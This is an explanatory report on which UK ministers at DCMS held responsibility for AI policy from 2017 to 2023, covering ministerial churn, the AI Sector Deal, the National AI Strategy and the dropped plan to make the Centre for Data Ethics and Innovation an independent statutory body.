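# UK digital ministers and secretaries of state responsible for AI, 2017 to 2023

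## Who was responsible for AI at DCMS

From July 2017 to February 2023, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) shared responsibility for UK government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In that time the government agreed an AI Sector Deal with industry (2018), published a National AI Strategy (2021) and began work on a white paper (a document setting out proposed policy) on regulating AI. It also set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI. Seven people headed DCMS during the period. Ten junior ministers held parts of its digital work, including Matt Hancock, who also headed the department.

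DCMS began as a culture ministry. By the end of the 2010s, half of its policy work concerned the digital and online sectors, according to *How DCMS does digital* (Civil Service, 2019), an article by the department's most senior official. "Digital" was added to the department's name in 2017 because of that growth. AI was one part of a portfolio that also included broadband, museums, gambling and the Commonwealth Games.

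### How a British department works

A secretary of state heads each large department, sits in the cabinet and answers for the department's whole strategy. The junior ministers below are either ministers of state (the senior rank) or parliamentary under-secretaries of state, and each has a list of duties, usually called a brief or portfolio. Ministers are politicians, nearly all of them members of the Commons or the Lords. Civil servants draft policy and run programmes, and they stay when ministers or governments change. A permanent secretary, whom ministers do not choose, leads them. When DCMS got a new one in 2023, *New Permanent Secretary appointed at DCMS* recorded that the head of the civil service had made the appointment with the prime minister's agreement. The official who wrote the 2019 article had been permanent secretary since 2013 and had by then worked for six secretaries of state.

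In a reshuffle, the prime minister changes several ministers at once, promoting some, moving others sideways and dropping the rest. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, lists personal relationships, political loyalty and expertise among the things prime ministers consider when choosing ministers, in *Ministerial appointments, resignations, reshuffles*. The institute calls frequent changes of minister "churn" and complains that each new minister has to learn the brief and build working relationships from scratch.

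### The secretaries of state

| Secretary of state | Dates | Days | Prime minister | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karen Bradley | 3 July 2017 – 8 January 2018 | 189 | Theresa May | Became Northern Ireland secretary |
| Matt Hancock | 8 January – 9 July 2018 | 182 | Theresa May | Became health secretary |
| Jeremy Wright | 9 July 2018 – 24 July 2019 | 380 | Theresa May | Boris Johnson dismissed him on taking office |
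| Nicky Morgan | 24 July 2019 – 13 February 2020 | 204 | Boris Johnson | Left in a reshuffle, having already given up her Commons seat |
| Oliver Dowden | 13 February 2020 – 15 September 2021 | 580 | Boris Johnson | Became minister without portfolio and co-chairman of the Conservative Party |
| Nadine Dorries | 15 September 2021 – 6 September 2022 | 356 | Boris Johnson | Left when Liz Truss became prime minister |
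| Michelle Donelan | 6 September 2022 – 7 February 2023 | 154 | Liz Truss, then Rishi Sunak | Moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |

The table starts Bradley's term when the department changed its name, but she had run it since 14 July 2016, as TheyWorkForYou's *Karen Bradley* shows.

As far as the reasons are known, only Donelan's move had anything to do with technology policy. Hancock's is the clearest example of a move unrelated to it. He had been digital minister since July 2016 and was the only one of the seven to have held that job before running the department. On 9 July 2018, when Hancock had been secretary of state for six months, Johnson resigned as foreign secretary over the government's Brexit proposals. May replaced Johnson with the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, and, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Matt Hancock replaces Jeremy Hunt as health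 secretary* (2018) reported, made Hancock health secretary.

Two more secretaries of state left when the prime minister changed. UK Fundraising's *Nicky Morgan appointed DCMS Secretary of State* (2019) described Wright as sacked, and Dorries left as Truss formed her first cabinet. Morgan did not stand in the December 2019 election but took a seat in the Lords so that she could stay in the post, as RadioToday's *Oliver Dowden takes over as Culture Secretary* (2020) explained. She stayed for two more months before Dowden replaced her. Dowden lost the job in the September 2021 reshuffle, and Mann's *Dorries new DCMS Secretary; Dowden demoted* (2021) called his move effectively a demotion. Donelan kept the post when Sunak took over from Truss in October 2022, according to Mann's *Donelan retains DCMS brief* (2022).

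### The junior ministers

| Junior minister | Dates | Post | Digital, data or AI duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Hancock | July 2016 – 8 January 2018 | Minister of state, digital | Data, digital economy, digital technology, cyber security |
| Margot James | 9 January 2018 – 18 July 2019 | Minister of state, digital and creative industries | Digital, broadband, online safety |
| Matt Warman | 26 July 2019 – February 2020 | Under-secretary, digital and broadband | Digital and tech policy, broadband, cyber security, online harms |
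| Nigel Adams | July 2019 – February 2020 | Minister of state, sport, media and creative industries | Data |
| Caroline Dinenage | 13 February 2020 – September 2021 | Minister of state, digital and culture | Online harms and digital skills; at first also digital and tech policy |
| John Whittingdale | February 2020 – September 2021 | Minister of state, media and data | Data |
| Matt Warman | February 2020 – 16 September 2021 | Under-secretary, digital infrastructure | Broadband and cyber security; later also tech growth policy and AI |
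| Chris Philp | 17 September 2021 – 7 July 2022 | Under-secretary, tech and the digital economy | Tech policy and AI |
| Julia Lopez | 16 September 2021 – 6 July 2022; 7 September 2022 – 7 February 2023 | Minister of state, media, data and digital infrastructure | Data, telecoms, cyber security, digital identity |
| Matt Warman | 7 July – 7 September 2022 | Minister of state | Probably Lopez's brief, including data |
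| Damian Collins | 8 July – 27 October 2022 | Under-secretary, tech and the digital economy | Digital strategy, tech policy, Office for AI |
| Paul Scully | 27 October 2022 – 7 February 2023 | Under-secretary, tech and the digital economy | As Collins |

"Digital minister" is a convenient label for whichever of these people was in charge of technology policy, but the official title is a poor guide to who that was. In June 2017 it was clearly Hancock. DCMS (2017) lists fourteen duties for him, including data, the digital economy and digital technology, but not AI. AI is also missing from the official duties of the post that James took over, *Minister for Digital and the Creative Industries*. Any work the two did on AI therefore fell under broader duties.

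After James resigned in July 2019, the job was split. Warman, a new under-secretary, took digital and tech policy, and Adams took data. Adams's title did not mention data, but *Minister of State (Minister for Sport, Media and Creative Industries)* puts "Data and the National Archives" last in a list of responsibilities that begins with sport.

Seven months later Johnson's reshuffle divided the work among three ministers. DCMS (2020) announced on 17 February that Dinenage would have digital and tech policy, Whittingdale would have data, and Warman would have broadband, mobile coverage, the telecoms supply chain and cyber security. *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Infrastructure)*, the later official description of Warman's job, adds "Tech growth policy and AI", while *Minister of State (Minister for Digital and Culture)* no longer lists tech policy among Dinenage's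 duties. Neither page dates the change, which must have happened between February 2020 and September 2021. So the first DCMS junior minister with AI named in his duties was Warman, whose main work was broadband and security.

From September 2021 the division of responsibility was easier to see. Philp spoke for the department on AI, and Lopez dealt with data. The official page for Philp's post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, names him as a past holder but is an unreliable guide to his duties. It lists the AI Safety Institute, which did not exist until more than a year after he had left. The page for his two successors, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy*, is a better guide. It lists the Office for AI third of ten duties and gambling ninth.

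Philp and Lopez quit in the mass resignations that forced Johnson to resign in July 2022. Warman returned for two months as a minister of state, and SoloAzar's *DCMS adds Warman and Collins to ministerial line-up* (2022) inferred from his rank that he would take Lopez's portfolio. Collins took over Philp's portfolio. Lopez returned to her old job when Truss became prime minister that September, and Scully replaced Collins in October.

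### The other half of the brief

The DCMS minister whose portfolio included AI was responsible for only part of the government's AI policy. DCMS covered the digital economy, data policy and the CDEI, while BEIS covered science, research funding and industrial strategy. The two departments shared the Office for AI, the civil service unit that did most of the detailed work. The AI Council, an independent committee of experts, advised the government as a whole.

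The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (October 2019) shows how thinly responsibility for AI was spread. At BEIS, Chris Skidmore was responsible for science, research, innovation and technology, and was also a minister at the Department for Education. Nadhim Zahawi was responsible for delivering the industrial strategy and the sector deals, including the one for AI. Andrea Leadsom oversaw both ministers as business secretary. AI is not named in any of their listed duties. Together with Morgan, Warman and Adams at DCMS, six ministers had some claim to responsibility for AI policy at the same time, and nobody below the prime minister was in charge of all of it.

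Responsibility for data also moved between departments. DCMS took over data policy from the Government Digital Service, a unit in the Cabinet Office, in 2018. In July 2020 Johnson moved responsibility for the government's own use of data from DCMS to the Cabinet Office, as Computer Weekly reported. Lopez, the Cabinet Office minister for digital government, went to DCMS a year later, and James had moved there from BEIS in January 2018, according to her official biography, *Margot James*. They must have brought some knowledge with them, though nobody seems to have planned the moves for that purpose.

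Because responsibility for AI was divided, part of the brief stayed with someone else, at BEIS or elsewhere in DCMS, when a digital minister left. The joint unit of officials also carried on. But the division made it hard to say which minister was answerable when something did not happen.

### How long they lasted

Between Hancock's appointment on 8 January 2018 and the break-up of the department on 7 February 2023, six secretaries of state served one after another. In days:

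182 + 380 + 204 + 580 + 356 + 154 = 1,856

The six secretaries of state after Bradley served 61 months in total, an average of 309 days, or about ten months each. Dowden's 19 months raised the average, while Hancock, Morgan and Donelan each served less than seven. If Bradley is included from when she took office in 2016, the average is a little over eleven months.

For the digital ministers the answer depends on what one counts. Taking James, Warman (his first, unbroken spell as a minister), Philp, Collins and Scully as the line of succession:

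555 + 783 + 293 + 111 + 103 = 1,845

The 61 months divided among five ministers give an average of 369 days, or twelve months. This overstates how long ministers typically held tech policy, because Warman did not have it for all of his 26 months. The brief passed from James to Warman, to Dinenage, back to Warman, then to Philp, Collins and Scully. Those seven stretches averaged under nine months. However, Scully kept his post when it moved to DSIT and stayed until November 2023, and counting his full term raises the five-minister average to fourteen months.

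The government publishes no figures to compare these with. Asked in 2023 for average tenures in fourteen offices, the Cabinet Office replied that it does not calculate them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2023). The usual figures come from the Institute for Government's database of ministers, which covers about six decades. A summary on Smart Thinking gives the average tenure of secretaries of state over the whole period as a little over two years in a post. It gives two years and four months for those appointed before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and one year and three months for those appointed after it. DCMS's ten months is about two-thirds of the post-referendum average, which was already unusually low. Brexit and four prime ministers explain much of the general fall, but not why ministers' tenures were shorter at DCMS than at other departments.

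The culture job was unstable even before it included AI. Tessa Jowell held it for six years from 2001, but Dorries was the tenth secretary of state in eleven years, according to a count by the institute's associate Gavin Freeguard that Computer Weekly quoted. New Statesman (2020) found that culture was among the departments where average tenure in the 2010s was below two years, along with justice, defence, and work and pensions, while ministers stayed longer in the great offices of state, such as the Treasury and the Foreign Office. Prime ministers used DCMS as a step towards more senior posts, and continued to do so after "Digital" was added to its name.

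Turnover among the junior ministers looks less exceptional. When the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2018* (2018) came out that January, 85 of the government's 122 ministers were new in post since the election seven months earlier. Housing is the institute's standard example of damage from churn. *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot about the last six decades in UK politics*, also from the institute, counts 25 junior housing ministers and 23 chief secretaries to the Treasury since 1997. Over 27 or 28 years, that is an average of roughly 13 to 15 months each. A digital minister at DCMS could expect to stay for about the same time or slightly less, in a field where the department was still working out its policy.

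## From the AI Sector Deal to the National AI Strategy, 2017 to 2021

### The Hall-Pesenti review and the Sector Deal

The first large piece of AI policy in these years came from outside government. In 2017 Karen Bradley and the business secretary, Greg Clark, commissioned an independent review of the AI industry, as Trendall reported in *Government urged to create dedicated AI programme for public sector* (2017). The reviewers were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, head of BenevolentAI's technology division. They published 18 recommendations on 15 October. According to the UK Government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), they wanted an industry-funded master's programme, conversion courses to bring a wider range of people into AI, easier access to data, and a national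 role for the Alan Turing Institute, a data science research centre. Clark said the government would work towards a sector deal, an agreement in which ministers and an industry each commit money and effort.

Bradley left less than three months later, before there was a deal. The change made little difference, because her successor, Hancock, had been digital minister while Hall and Pesenti were writing their review. He and Clark announced the AI Sector Deal on 26 April 2018.

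The government advertised the deal as worth almost £1 billion. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) gives a total of up to £950 million from government, industry and universities, of which £603 million was new money and £342 million, more than a third, came from existing budgets. The largest item specific to AI was £300 million for university research in AI and data science. The government put another £100 million into centres for doctoral training, with industry expected to add about £60 million, and aimed to support at least 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025. The deal also included £93 million for robots that could work in places like nuclear sites and deep mines, £20 million for AI in services such as law and insurance, and £20 million for a fund for technology companies with ideas for improving public services. Smaller commitments included fellowships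 to keep leading researchers in the country and an industry-funded master's degree for about 200 students a year.

Hancock and Clark also used the deal to set up two bodies. The AI Council would bring together people from industry and universities to oversee the deal and advise ministers. The Office for AI would work with the council "to create and deliver the AI strategy". The government therefore promised a strategy in April 2018, but took almost three and a half years and four more secretaries of state to produce one.

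### James, Wright and Morgan

Margot James became digital minister the day after Hancock's promotion. In her Institute for Government interview, *Margot James*, she contrasted this appointment with her first ministerial job, at BEIS, where all the ministers had been new. At DCMS she took over directly from Hancock, who was now her boss, which gave her "some continuity". She still objected to one policy that he had been content with as digital minister and that officials were strongly attached to, and she said she could not have changed it without his support.

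This arrangement lasted exactly six months and had more to do with other parts of the brief than with AI. James wanted to master two subjects quickly, telecoms and data protection, the second because a bill was already halfway through Parliament. She relied heavily on her officials for both.

By the time Hancock left in July 2018, the Sector Deal had a budget and a list of tasks, and Jeremy Wright mostly had to carry them out. James remained the minister who spoke about it. *Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference*, given in November 2018, described the Office for AI as a central hub of expertise for the whole of government. The Budget had just given the office a review to lead on where AI could be most useful in public services, and had provided £50 million for the research fellowships. The AI Council had a chair, the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, but James could say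 only that it was almost ready to launch. It began work in 2019. The UK Government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), a progress report published that May, focused on skills, talent and leadership.

The main new digital policy of Wright's year in office concerned online safety. James had persuaded the government to abandon voluntary codes of conduct for companies such as Facebook and Google, which led to the Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. She resigned that July over Brexit and the approaching change of prime minister.

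Nicky Morgan was secretary of state for less than seven months, with a general election in the middle. In autumn 2019 the Alan Turing Institute named the first five of the research fellows promised in the Sector Deal, but this followed from decisions made before she took office. Johnson had chosen Matt Warman, her minister for tech policy, mainly for his knowledge of broadband. Wright and Morgan kept the existing AI programme going, which was probably what it needed, and neither seems to have taken AI policy in a new direction.

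### What became of the promises

Hall and Pesenti's idea for conversion courses did well despite frequent changes of minister. In the Sector Deal, industry agreed only to help assess whether such courses would be useful. By October 2020 the government was funding up to 1,000 scholarships on courses with 2,500 places. More than 1,200 students enrolled in the first year, over 40 per cent of them women, and 70 per cent studied outside London and the South East, according to the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The chancellor funded 2,000 more scholarships in autumn 2021, by which time six secretaries of state at DCMS had been responsible for the policy.

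Data trusts did less well. A data trust is a legal arrangement in which an independent body looks after data for the organisations that share it. Hall and Pesenti proposed them, Hancock and Clark put them in the Sector Deal, and in late 2018 the Office for AI began work on pilots with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit. Two years later Caroline Dinenage told the House of Lords that the government was happy for the institute to take the work forward. In May 2022 Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who led the Lords' work on AI, complained in a debate that there had been too little recent progress (Hansard, 2022).

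Dinenage said this was because businesses are reluctant to share commercially confidential data with their competitors, which is a more convincing reason than the turnover of ministers. Unlike a conversion course, which needs money, a university and students, a data trust also needs rival companies to cooperate, and no minister could simply order that, however long they stayed in post.

The rest of the Sector Deal's commitments were complete by September 2021, when the AI Council discussed what to do next.

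### Two ministers at one hearing

The Lords had more continuity on AI policy than DCMS did. A select committee under Clement-Jones published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* in April 2018. Its main conclusion, as summarised in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, was that ethics belonged at the centre of AI development. James delivered the government's response with Sam Gyimah, the science minister at BEIS. In 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, brought several of the original members back to check on progress.

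The Lords wrote to the science minister on 27 February 2020, two weeks after Johnson's reshuffle, and received no reply until 16 September, according to the correspondence listed in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*. The pandemic is a likelier cause of the delay than the reshuffle.

Dinenage, from DCMS, and Amanda Solloway, the science minister at BEIS, represented the government at the hearing on 14 October. They had agreed beforehand who would answer which question, and Solloway took the one about the government's AI strategy. She described what the Sector Deal had delivered, then named several documents that would set out future plans, including a foreign and defence policy review, a digital strategy and a strategy from the main research funding body. She remarked that "there are lots of strategies" (House of Lords Liaison Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2020),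 but none of those she named was a national strategy for AI.

Later Solloway produced a grid showing which part of government did what. She said she had asked for it because she was not quite sure herself. Dinenage admitted that it looked complicated but said of the spread of duties, "I see that as a strength." She was in her sixth government department and had seen how departments work in isolation. As a health minister she had published a strategy for carers that began as a health document and ended up signed by seven ministers from seven departments. She argued that if one minister were responsible for AI, the other departments might lose interest. Clement-Jones called this the most sophisticated argument against a single AI minister that he had heard.

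This is a reasonable argument about getting departments to take part, but it is weaker as an account of who decides, since the carers strategy had a minister in charge of it. The hearing also gave a small example of what could go wrong. Data was in John Whittingdale's brief rather than Dinenage's, and she spoke of the National Data Strategy as still to come, although her own department had published it the month before.

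The civil servant beside them was also new. Lorna Gratton, DCMS's director of digital and technology policy and joint head of the Office for AI, had taken over in May from Gila Sacks, who had left for NHS Test and Trace. Gratton was standing in for her colleague Sana Khareghani, who was ill. In 2020 DCMS changed its secretary of state, the minister for tech policy and the senior official within about three months, although officials usually outlast ministers. The people who had been involved in AI policy longest were outside advisers such as Hall, who had written the 2017 review, signed the Sector Deal and joined the AI Council. She also gave evidence to the Lords that morning.

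### From the Lords' request to Dowden's strategy

The Liaison Committee's report, published on 18 December 2020, praised the government for setting up a range of expert bodies but called for better coordination, beginning with a Cabinet committee on AI. This standing group of senior ministers would first commission and approve a five-year strategy, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020).

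Dinenage and Solloway signed the UK Government's reply, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), on 22 February 2021. Dinenage's signature suggests that AI had not yet moved to Warman's brief. The ministers did not agree to set up the proposed committee, and they defended the division of responsibility between DCMS, BEIS and the Cabinet Office on much the same grounds as Dinenage had at the hearing. They said only that the government was considering a written national strategy, which would cover how to govern AI policy, including at Cabinet committee level.

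Law firms read the government's response differently. Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report* reported to the firm's clients that the government would not commission a five-year strategy. Slaughter and May chose a milder word for its headline, *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee’s recommendations regarding AI strategy*. The second reading is closer to the text, because ministers turned down the committee's recommendation at least for the time being and left open the question of a strategy.

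They did so because they had already received a second request, from the AI Council. Its AI Roadmap, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations, and the central one was a national AI strategy. The council had finished a version of the roadmap by the previous October, when Solloway told the Lords that she was waiting for it to be published. In March 2021, less than a month after the reply to the Lords, Oliver Dowden announced that the government would publish a strategy later that year.

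It is hard to say how much credit Dowden deserves for the strategy. Hancock and Clark had promised one in 2018, and both the Lords and the government's advisers had asked for one in the previous three months. But a minister still had to agree, and Dowden did. He was also the only secretary of state in the period who stayed long enough to receive the advice, act on it and see most of the drafting done.

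The Lords had asked for a five-year AI strategy and a Cabinet committee on AI. The government published a ten-year strategy but did not create the committee. The nearest equivalent was the National Science and Technology Council, a ministerial group that Johnson set up in 2021 to cover all of science and technology.

### The September 2021 reshuffle

On 9 September 2021 officials from the Office for AI briefed the AI Council on the strategy. Six days later Johnson replaced Dowden with Nadine Dorries, then dismissed Whittingdale, Dinenage and Warman. Computer Weekly noted that Whittingdale had celebrated the first anniversary of the National Data Strategy on Twitter the previous Friday.

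Warman described his dismissal in the Institute for Government's *Ministers Reflect Matt Warman* (2023). He was on the terrace at Parliament with other anxious colleagues when a text message told him to expect a call from the prime minister. Johnson politely explained that he sometimes had to make space, and said that Warman was young and had a future. Warman was astonished and upset. Johnson and the chief whip both later apologised and told him they had not wanted to lose him. "Reshuffles are not rational processes," Warman concluded. He thought his own mistake was not telling the whips, who manage the party's MPs, about his work. That summer he had gone to Cumbria for the day to face residents angry about broadband, and nobody in the room where Johnson made the decisions seems to have known.

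Nothing in this account suggests that Johnson was dissatisfied with AI policy, or was thinking about it at all. When asked what he was proudest of, Warman named broadband and national security, not AI. He found the work much the same under Morgan, Dowden and, when he came back in 2022, Dorries, partly because he was dealing with broadly the same teams of officials. But he thought each reshuffle had a drawback, because a minister who already knew the subject could skip perhaps a month of having the basics explained.

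Dorries took office on a Wednesday, Chris Philp started that Friday, and by the following Monday Dorries was publicising the AI strategy. Philp launched it on Wednesday 22 September, in his first speech in the job. In *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit*, Philp (2021) cited his physics degree and a distribution company he had helped to found at 21 as his credentials. He thanked the AI Council and credited the Office for AI, which he said had "led on developing the Strategy" and had spoken to hundreds of organisations and individuals.

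### Who wrote it, and what the new ministers could change

The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) support Philp's account. By 9 September the strategy already had a ten-year vision, short-, medium- and long-term actions, and three "pillars": investing in the skills, data, computing power and finance that AI needs; spreading its benefits to every region and sector; and regulating it in a way that favours innovation and protects the public. Thirteen days later, Dorries's statement to Parliament, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), set out the same pillars in the same words.

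Officials wrote the strategy using evidence from the council and a survey that drew over 400 responses, and Dowden's ministerial team oversaw nearly all of the work. Dorries signed the foreword with the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been in post since January. Philp could still choose what to stress, and he told his audience that the government would keep regulatory intervention to a minimum and take a "permissive" approach. This was blunter than the strategy's wording but consistent with it.

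A larger change would have been difficult because it would have meant negotiating again with the many departments that had contributed. Dorries could have delayed publication, however. The council was still discussing the timing on 9 September, including how the strategy would fit with the coming Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. A cautious new secretary of state might have taken a few weeks to read the strategy properly. Dorries went ahead, so this change of ministers barely delayed AI policy.

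### How much the government delivered

Ministers have more influence over what happens after publication. The government had set deadlines of three, six and twelve months for the strategy's actions and promised detailed, measurable delivery plans before the end of 2021. The AI Action Plan came out on 18 July 2022, and the table shows the status of some of the promises that are easier to check as of that date.

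| Promise | Due | Position on 18 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDEI roadmap on checking that AI systems are trustworthy | December 2021 | Published on time |
| Defence AI Strategy | December 2021 | Published in June 2022 |
| Detailed delivery plan | End of 2021 | Published that day |
| Study of transparency about algorithms in government | March 2022 | Done, with a first standard published |
| Pilot of a hub for AI technical standards | March 2022 | Set up |
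| White paper on AI regulation | March 2022 | Not published |

The government had also gone beyond the original text in places. In May 2022 Lord Parkinson, who spoke for DCMS in the Lords, pointed to 1,000 more PhD places as well as the new scholarships, according to Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). Clement-Jones thought the strategy's objectives were "absolutely spot on" and paid tribute to the Office for AI and to Khareghani, who was leaving as its director. But he could see no mechanism to make public bodies comply with the standards and guidelines they now had for using AI, and he still wanted coordination at the highest level.

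The record is mixed, and most of the items that slipped needed agreement across government. Turnover at DCMS does not explain the delay well. Dorries and Philp were both in post from September 2021 until July 2022, so the deadlines for the delivery plan and the white paper passed during one of the department's calmer periods. The delivery plan then came out despite the next upheaval, eleven days after Philp resigned and ten days after his successor, Damian Collins, became a minister.

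## The promised independence of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

### What the centre was for

Hancock opened a public consultation on the CDEI in June 2018. The centre grew out of a manifesto commitment on data ethics, and the chancellor had promised money for it in the autumn 2017 Budget, before Hancock became secretary of state. In DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), Hancock proposed that the centre find gaps in the rules on data and AI, promote good practice, and advise the government on what to change. The CDEI would not regulate anyone, because existing regulators covered the sectors that used AI.

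Some of the most awkward questions for the CDEI concerned the government itself. Respondents to the consultation, for example, wanted it to examine how the police used predictive algorithms. In a November 2018 speech, James called the CDEI "absolutely crucial" to public trust and praised a system that the Department for Work and Pensions used to uncover large-scale benefit fraud. A minister promoting AI in public services has a reason to prefer gentle advice about it.

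DCMS also had a good deal of control over the new centre. The staff were DCMS civil servants, and the chair answered to the secretary of state and had to agree each year's work programme with them. Hancock planned to solve this by putting the CDEI on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament would establish the centre and set out its powers, so a minister could not abolish it or change its job on their own.

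The CDEI's powers were never settled. Some respondents suggested a right to request information, but DCMS did not commit to one. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, published in September 2023, describes the CDEI's board as once poised to hold public bodies to account for their algorithms. That role goes further than anything DCMS promised in 2018, when it planned an independent adviser.

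### The promise, 2018 to 2020

Hancock wanted to legislate "as soon as possible", which he said would be critical to the centre's long-term capacity, independence and authority. He became health secretary while the consultation was still open, and Wright published the results on 20 November 2018.

Most of the more than 100 responses to the department supported a statutory footing, but respondents widely agreed that this should follow a trial period. In DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), Wright kept Hancock's promise but attached more conditions to it. The government would legislate "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if it could secure the necessary approvals and a place in the legislative timetable, and after assessing what powers the centre needed. Until then the CDEI would be an interim advisory committee. As safeguards, Wright added that the government would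 answer the centre's main recommendations within six months and that the secretary of state would lay the centre's annual report before Parliament.

Wright also named the board that day. The chair was Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster, and the members included the fertility expert Lord Winston and Dame Patricia Hodgson, a former head of the communications regulator Ofcom, as Hellard reported in *UK gov appoints first seats for Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*.

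In the Commons, Labour's Liam Byrne criticised the lack of a statutory basis for the centre's independence, according to UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. James gave a firmer answer than Wright had given in writing. She said the government fully intended the CDEI to be "totally independent of the Government in due course" and would legislate when parliamentary time allowed. She believed the centre could become a world-leading authority only on that basis (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018).

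The difficulty was a lack of parliamentary time. In February 2019 Taylor told a Commons committee that little was available and that he hoped to address the matter early in 2020, Research Professional News reported. Brexit was taking up most of the Commons' attention, and a secretary of state who stayed longer than Wright would have faced the same problem.

By 5 February 2020 Wright and James had both left their posts, but Taylor was still making the case for statutory status, now to a cross-party group of parliamentarians. He described the CDEI as a "meta-regulator" and said that statutory status would let it inquire into various subjects, according to Policy Connect (2020). He added that the centre had a mandate from the government but would not be afraid to challenge it.

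The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, supported him that month by endorsing the plan for an independent, statutory CDEI. But it told the government to first clarify the overall purpose of the centre, which had opened 15 months earlier.

### Whittingdale's decision

Johnson's reshuffle the following week gave Whittingdale responsibility for data. In July, less than five months later, an MP asked whether it was still government policy to make the CDEI an independent, statutory body. Whittingdale (2020), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, did not confirm that it was. He replied that the government was considering the centre's future functions, "which will inform decisions on its future status".

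DCMS then put that question to the public in its *UK National Data Strategy consultation*, which ran from September to December 2020. The consultation proposed three functions for the CDEI: monitoring AI, working with partner organisations, and testing practical interventions. It also asked how a change to statutory status would help. In DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), Warman said that officials were analysing the replies and would advise ministers in April 2021.

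The department was still undecided in late May, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Supporting new approaches to enable trustworthy data sharing and improve data access* (2021). By then the CDEI was already doing a fair amount of practical work with government departments, including a £2.6 million project with DCMS to find better data for training AI systems to detect illegal and harmful content online.

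Whittingdale announced his decision on 10 September 2021. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Whittingdale 2021), he said that an internal review and the consultation had persuaded him that responsible innovation needed more active support. The centre should now work on ministers' priorities, mainly "operationalising government's data and AI policy". He considered its existing status as an expert committee adequate for that job, and said the government was "not planning for it to be placed on a statutory footing at this time". He also dropped separate reporting to Parliament, one of Wright's two safeguards, so the CDEI would face the same parliamentary scrutiny as any other part of DCMS.

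The reasoning is sound if one accepts the new role, since a unit that helps departments carry out government policy has little need to be independent of the government. But Hancock and James had wanted independence for a body that would tell ministers where their policy or the law fell short, and Whittingdale did not explain why such a body was no longer needed. He also did not disclose what respondents had said about statutory status.

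He lost his job in the reshuffle the following week. His successor, Lopez, opened the first meeting of the CDEI's new advisory board on 27 October. According to the minutes, she told members they could help by building trust and working through difficult questions about data sharing (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). There is no sign that she or any later minister reconsidered the decision.

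### The end of the advisory board

Whittingdale's new board had both old and new members. Its deputy chair, Edwina Dunn, served as interim chair while DCMS looked for a permanent one, and DCMS was still looking when Lopez met the board. In March 2023 the board had another interim chair, Neil Lawrence, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the centre had just moved to DSIT with the rest of the AI brief (minutes, Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The CDEI had been part of a department from the start, so the move affected its independence less than it might seem.

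The board closed on 9 September 2023. The Record found that DSIT made no public announcement and updated the board's web page without alerting subscribers. A board member said the government had told them at short notice, around August, that it would wind the board up and consult individual experts from a pool instead. The member had assumed the board would continue. Lawrence had "strong suspicions" about the closure and said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand.

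A DSIT spokesperson told The Record that the members had been appointed for a fixed period, which had ended, and Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, gave the Lords the same explanation in October (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023)). Whittingdale had announced the board on 10 September 2021, exactly two years before its last day, which supports this explanation and makes "sacks" in The Record's headline too strong. But fixed terms can be renewed, and DSIT chose not to renew these or appoint anyone else. Marion Oswald, one of the members, called the board's end a "disbanding" in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's own farewell article, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023).

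### Was it the turnover of ministers?

The best evidence that ministerial turnover damaged the CDEI comes from a former senior official who spoke anonymously to The Record. The official said that when the centre opened, people assumed it would be put on a statutory footing or at least moved outside the department. By the time of the centre's fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government was much less clear about its purpose. "They weren't invested in what we were doing," the official said of ministers, and the Office for AI was also struggling to get their attention.

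The count of four prime ministers is correct: May, Johnson, Truss and Sunak. The count of seven secretaries of state depends on the starting point. Counting from the 2017 Budget, when Bradley ran DCMS, Donelan was the seventh. Counting from Hancock's consultation, she was the sixth, and the total reaches seven only if it includes Chloe Smith, who ran DSIT for about three months in 2023 while Donelan was on maternity leave. Counting from the centre's opening in November 2018, there were five, or six with Smith, which is still a lot for a body less than five years old.

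The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Whittingdale dropped the promise in September 2021, under the second of the four prime ministers and more than a year before Sunak took office. Whittingdale had been responsible for data, and Dowden had run the department, for about 19 months, which made them one of the most stable teams DCMS had in the period. They had a review, a consultation and official advice to draw on. Lack of parliamentary time is also a weak explanation by then, because Johnson had won a large majority in December 2019. The decision looks considered, and ministers who had stayed even longer might well have made it too.

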